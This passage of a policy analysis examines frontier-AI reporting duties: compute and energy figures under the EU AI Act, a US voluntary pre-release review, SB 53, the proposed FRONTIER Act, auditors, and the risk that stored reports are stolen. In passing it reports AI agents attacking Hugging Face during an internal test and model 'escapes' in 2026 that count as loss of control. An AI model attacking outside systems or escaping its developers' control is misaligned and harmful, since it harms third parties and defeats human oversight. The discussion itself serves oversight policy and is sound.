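The table shows why energy use is a poor check on declared computation. Suppose a company reports using 30,000 MWh to train a model. On A100 chips, that is enough electricity for slightly less than 10^25 operations, just below the European threshold. On B200 chips, it is enough for almost 7 × 10^25. Knowing which chips the company used removes most of the uncertainty, but plausible differences in utilisation and overhead still leave the estimate uncertain by a factor of about two. The declared computation is supposed to be accurate to 30%, so the estimate from energy use is less precise than the figure it would check.

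An official who knows which chips a company used and how long they ran doesn't need the electricity figure, because the hardware formula gives the number of operations directly. The form already asks for both. When a company has estimated its energy use from its computation, as the Act allows, comparing the two figures checks only the company's arithmetic. Companies commonly estimate energy this way. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, gives deriving energy consumption as a reason why companies already track computation.

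An electricity meter would provide independent evidence, but it measures the use of a whole data centre, so a company could hide an undeclared training run at a large site. A run of 10^26 operations on B200 chips, spread over 90 days, draws about 20 megawatts on average, or 2% of the load of a one-gigawatt site. Even on H100 chips, the run would need only 57 megawatts.

Much larger runs would be easier to detect. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations might be possible by 2030 and would need about five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply. Grid operators would notice that much demand, so a reporting duty would not be needed to find such a run.

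### Who needs the figure?

Energy data serves real aims. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, cites International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used up to 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that their demand will double by 2030. Grid operators need to know where new demand will appear, when it will peak and how fast it will grow. Climate officials need to know how much carbon the local power stations emit. Regulators who set household electricity prices have to decide who pays for new lines and power stations.

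A model's training total helps with almost none of this. It covers months of past use at unnamed sites and leaves out the electricity the model consumes when millions of people use it. The middle estimate for a training run of 10^25 operations is about 0.003% of the roughly 415 million megawatt-hours that the world's data centres consumed in 2024.

Duties on data centres fit these aims better. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, as revised in 2023, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing load must report every year to a European database on their electricity and water use, how much heat they reuse and how much of their power is renewable. The public can see only totals. The duty applies to sites in the EU, so it does not cover the training of a frontier model in Texas or Tennessee.

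The United States is moving in the same direction with the EIA's proposed compulsory survey of data centres. The EIA already produces statistics about the electricity system and would use the figures for that work. Constitutional objections would probably fail, since even the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from the power they buy.

The European duty to record a model's energy use would very likely pass a proportionality test. The AI Act names environmental protection among its aims, so a court would probably accept that purpose and find that energy records may contribute to it. Data-centre reports would not fully replace these records, because comparing or labelling models by energy use requires a figure for each model. The burden on developers is also small.

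The AI Office would find it harder to justify requesting the figure as evidence about safety. A company could reply that the chip records provide the same information more accurately and are already on file. The Belgian lawyers won on a similar argument, and the Court of Justice might again refuse to accept a purpose added later. The environmental aim would also be hard to rely on under the Code. The office cannot make a model use less electricity merely because it uses a lot, so it is hard to identify a task for which the figure would be "strictly necessary". If the Commission introduces a label, that could provide such a task. For now, companies must record a figure that the office has little reason to request, and the officials who could use energy data can't see it.

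### What the companies objected to in 2025

Model providers objected to the energy and computation items in early 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code. Their joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* argued that the draft went beyond the Act, that no agreed methods existed, and that the details could expose trade secrets or help someone attack a data centre. The companies wanted to report in broad bands instead of giving the number and type of chips.

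They got part of what they wanted. On the final form, developers don't have to state where the data centres are, who owns them, what the electricity cost or how much carbon it produced. But the AI Office can still get precise figures, including the number of days each type of chip ran.

The secrecy objection has some force, because anyone who knows a model's computation and the amount of training data can use the six-times formula to estimate its number of parameters, which many companies don't publish. That is a good reason to keep the figures confidential and to give national authorities only the nearest power of ten. But the AI Office can ask for the number of parameters anyway, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the figures from it.

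The complaint about methods is still correct. Arcep (2025), the French communications regulator, drew the opposite conclusion from it and called for common standards to measure AI's environmental impact. *Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive*, a policy brief, says that so little is known partly because technology companies restrict access to the data. Companies that hold the data needed to develop a reliable method can hardly expect officials to wait for one. But until such a method exists, a figure with two significant digits looks much more precise than it is.

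The sustainability group SDIA calls the Act's energy obligations "meager", partly because companies can report estimates. The duty is weak as climate policy. A stronger one would have to require metered data and cover everyday use of the models, which would cost companies more and still give the AI Office no information about whether a model is dangerous.

### The grades

Notification that a model has crossed a compute threshold is graded "worked elsewhere". The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act. Online platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, and the Commission uses those numbers to decide which platforms face the heavier duties. Zalando, a fashion retailer, disputed how the Commission had counted its users and lost in the General Court in 2025, so a count can work as a trigger even when its method is disputed. The AI Office may well have used notifications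 to choose which developers to question in August, but it hasn't said so.

The exact amount of computation is "untried". The Commission could use it to reset the threshold, and the AI Office could use it to find companies whose figures are inconsistent, but neither has announced doing so. Developers must already estimate the amount to know whether the law applies, so writing it down adds almost no work.

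Energy consumption is graded "no safety use". Regulators can lawfully require developers to report it, and the figure takes little work to estimate. It might one day support a label or a climate rule. People who defend the requirement should argue for it on the basis of those possible uses, and send the data to officials who work on electricity.

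## Could regulators get the same information with less burden?

At the necessity stage of a proportionality test, a company can win by naming a less burdensome measure that would work equally well. Lawmakers have five main alternatives to requiring every developer to file documents on a schedule.

| Alternative | What the authority gets | Who pays | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Sometimes more than a law would require, such as early access to a model | Companies, as much as they choose | Companies that stay out, and facts that embarrass those that take part |
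| Records the company keeps until an authority asks | The same documents, later | Companies, almost as much as for filing | Problems nobody suspects |
| One report for several authorities | The same text in every office | Companies, but only once | Questions that only one authority would ask |
| Outside auditors | A check on the company's own account | Companies, in fees and staff time | Whatever the auditor overlooks |
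| Testing by the authority | Evidence that doesn't depend on the company's account | Mostly the authority | How the company uses and guards the model |

### The voluntary framework in Washington

Federal policy in the United States relies on voluntary disclosure. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework with these steps:

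1. The government develops classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

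The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but would not reveal what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies knew the details. The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered and whether officials could share them with other governments.

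Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed at the White House. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It is voluntary but involves a lot of work. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who uses it.

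The framework leaves large gaps even if every leading company takes part. It excludes open models. The order's tests measure hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might not qualify. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, but a laboratory may use a model internally for months before that. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and one of the models involved was unreleased, so a review just before release would have come too late.

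Little is public about what companies have provided. In the best-documented case, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for officials in June and the administration approved a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The framework was not ready yet, so OpenAI was responding to a request without written terms.

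The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the result is effectively a licensing system. OpenAI agreed to a limited launch two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute to lawfully make the review compulsory.

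A voluntary arrangement is less burdensome than a legal duty only if companies can safely refuse. If they can't, it may protect them less than a legal duty would. A formal European request for information comes with a stated purpose and legal basis, and the company can challenge it in court, whereas an American company that agrees to an informal request to delay a launch has no decision to challenge.

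The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, prefers the voluntary approach for a similar reason. It points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test models before release since 2024 without any new law. It also warns that later administrations would use a compulsory checkpoint as a political tool. That danger is real, but the order against Anthropic shows that an administration can already use existing law this way.

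Voluntary arrangements have given American officials access to the models themselves, which no state reporting duty provides. Such arrangements are a much weaker source of bad news, because the company chooses what to hand over. The AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient.

### Files that stay with the company

The AI Act already lets companies hold much of the documentation it requires and hand it over only when an authority asks. This saves companies little work, but officials don't have to store and read documents they don't need, and there are fewer copies that could be stolen.

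The drawback is that a company can infer from a request what officials suspect. A laboratory that receives questions about one safeguard can edit that part of its records to look better before sending them. An authority could guard against this by requiring each company to submit a cryptographic hash of its records every quarter. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a tiny edit to the document produces a different code. Officials could later check that the records they received were the ones that existed when the company submitted the hash, and a thief who stole the hashes would learn practically nothing. The hash would not show whether the records were accurate.

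No such method helps with problems that nobody suspects, so stored records cannot replace incident reports.

### One report for several authorities

From January 2027, a laboratory that loses control of a model in a way that injures someone will have to report the incident to California, New York, two Illinois agencies and, if it has signed the European Code of Practice, the AI Office. Letting the laboratory send one report to all of these authorities would be the least controversial way to reduce this burden, because no authority would lose information it needs.

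SB 53 lets developers meet California's incident-reporting requirement by following a federal standard in some cases. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, even if it does not require companies to report to California. A developer must declare that it will use this option, and if it then breaks the federal standard, it also violates California law. The provision covers only incident reports and only federal rules, so a report to New York or the European Union doesn't count. Illinois similarly accepts a system card in place of a separate release report.

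Two federal proposals would go further by displacing state laws. One is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could displace the frontier laws of all three states. The draft would also establish CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, in statute.

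Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees and had taken no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Neither proposal had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

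The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, copies much of SB 53 but would send the reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers would also send summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These terms are still worth examining because the next Congress may reuse them.

The bill defines an incident more broadly than the states do. Theft of model weights and "loss of control" of a model would both count, even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but the escapes in the summer of 2026 would probably have qualified.

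The reports would also go to a department that could act on them. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then, after a written finding, for renewable 90-day periods. The company could get a hearing and go to court. Federal officials could not restrict a model on that ground in any other way. California's emergency office has no comparable power.

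In return, states could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A state could argue in court that an obligation dating from 2025 is not "new", and the sponsors could avoid that lawsuit by deleting the word. California's training-data law would probably survive, because the summaries it requires do not deal with catastrophic risk.

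State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue over violations. A company would write only one report, which reduces paperwork, but copies could end up in more than 50 offices, which increases the risk of a leak.

### Outside auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. This second requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

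The verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not tone down the findings first. The developer would also receive the annual audit report and have 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

The draft is inconsistent about how much of that annual report officials would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted version, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publication. If the first clause prevailed, the federal government would have the same information gap as Illinois.

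Audits don't reduce the burden on companies, which have to pay the auditors and open their records to them. But auditors can check a company's claims against its systems and staff, which a filing doesn't allow. They can do this without creating a new archive, because the bill lets companies make auditors read documents on the premises and restrict the notes they take.

The main weakness is that verifiers might not be independent. Each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, although the bill bars financial ties and any fee that depends on the result. Licensed verifiers would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Immunity would attract firms to a new and risky business, but it would remove one of their reasons to be careful. The main deterrent left would be the loss of a licence, which works only if the Under Secretary is willing to revoke licences even when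 there are few other verifiers.

### Who would read it all?

Testing by the authority gives the most reliable evidence about what a model can do, as the British results on GPT-6.2 Astra showed, but it needs many more experts than reading reports does. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Congress allowed up to $10 million for 2024 for the American institute that later became CAISI, while IFP recommends $84 million a year.

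The European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. That figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office has many duties besides supervising frontier models.

Reading reports takes less staff time. Under the FRONTIER Act, one of the largest developers might send the Under Secretary 15 documents a year: four summaries of internal risks, two verifier's reports, two replies to those reports, an audit and perhaps six unredacted publications. Five such companies would send 75. If two experts each spent a week on every document, they would do 150 weeks of work, equivalent to between three and four full-time employees.

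A national authority can afford that. It is less certain that a state emergency office can hire even three people who understand the documents, because it competes with the AI laboratories for them. The estimate also leaves out follow-up. An expert who finds something worrying may need a team of testers for a month, and without one the report has no effect.

### A file worth stealing

Burden estimates leave out the damage that theft of the reports would cause. A regulator's records of every laboratory's security measures and dangerous-capability results would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and the regulator may be easier to hack than the laboratories.

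In January 2024, hackers got into a system at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that held chemical plants' vulnerability assessments and site security plans. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files but could not rule out that they had seen them. Congress had let the law authorizing the collection lapse six months earlier, so the files were still at risk after the government had lost the authority to collect more. CISA is now one of the agencies that designed the voluntary framework for unreleased models.

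Hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system in 2016, read companies' results before publication and traded on them. The commission put the profits at more than $4 million.

Counting the risk of theft could substantially raise the estimated cost of reporting, as a rough calculation shows. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have cost companies about $1.5 million a year at the higher hourly rate. If theft of the resulting archive would do $1 billion of damage, a 0.15% yearly chance of theft would double that cost. The $1 billion is a guess, and the calculation should count only the risk added by the extra copy, because the information could also be stolen from the laboratory.

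Confidentiality rules reduce this risk to different degrees.

| Rule | Who may see the information | Sharing with other authorities | Duty to protect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 78 | People who apply the Act | Allowed within the EU; allowed with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement | Adequate cybersecurity, and deletion once the authority no longer needs the data |
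| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Officials, if the company asks for confidentiality | No disclosure unless the President finds that secrecy harms national defence | None specified, but a wilful leak can bring a year in prison |
| SB 53 | For internal-use summaries, staff with a specific need to know | Incident reports may go to the governor, legislature, federal government and other state agencies, after officials consider the risks | Protection of internal-use summaries from unauthorised access |
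| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Staff with a specific need to know | State attorneys general who opt in | Protection from unauthorised access |

Article 78 has the strictest security rules, and its deletion rule would have helped in the chemical case. It also requires officials to request only what is strictly necessary. The Defense Production Act punishes people who leak information but does not require anyone to secure the files against hackers.

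The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports from the federal freedom of information law but not incident reports or internal-use summaries. To withhold those, officials would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, and a journalist could challenge that in court.

These rules also make it harder for authorities to share reports across the Atlantic. SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign governments, and the AI Office would need a confidentiality arrangement before it could send an incident report abroad. A company that wanted EU and California authorities to have the same report would have to send it to both.

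The safest course is for regulators to collect less of the dangerous detail, either by reading it at the laboratory or by asking only for a summary. An incident report is much less useful to a thief than that detail, particularly after the company has fixed the weakness it describes.

### Ask everyone, or ask when there is cause?

A standing duty to report has three advantages. It produces comparable figures from every company, so officials can see when one laboratory's answer is unusual. It doesn't reveal what officials suspect, since every company answers the same questions. It can also deter carelessness, because managers know in advance that they will have to sign an answer every quarter.

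Supporters of requesting information only when there is cause can reply that the law favors their approach. An authority with a suspicion can state a precise purpose for its request, as European judges want, and the burden falls on the company that gave rise to the suspicion. Officials are also more likely to use information they asked for than information collected in bulk, such as California's file of charity donors.

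A regulator can wait until it has cause to request information if outsiders would notice a problem anyway, but frontier laboratories do much of their riskiest work where no outsider can see it. The AI Office could question OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 because both had announced their break-ins. In May, however, it had no way of knowing to ask about the German website.

A short regular report can give an authority cause to request a longer one. Suppose five companies each spent 10 hours a quarter reporting a few comparable figures, and each quarter the authority asked one of them for a full report that took 250 hours. The total would be 1,200 hours a year, against 5,000 if all five filed the full report every quarter. The real saving would be smaller, because the other four would still have to keep their records ready. But the authority would have only four full reports a year to read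 and protect, instead of 20.
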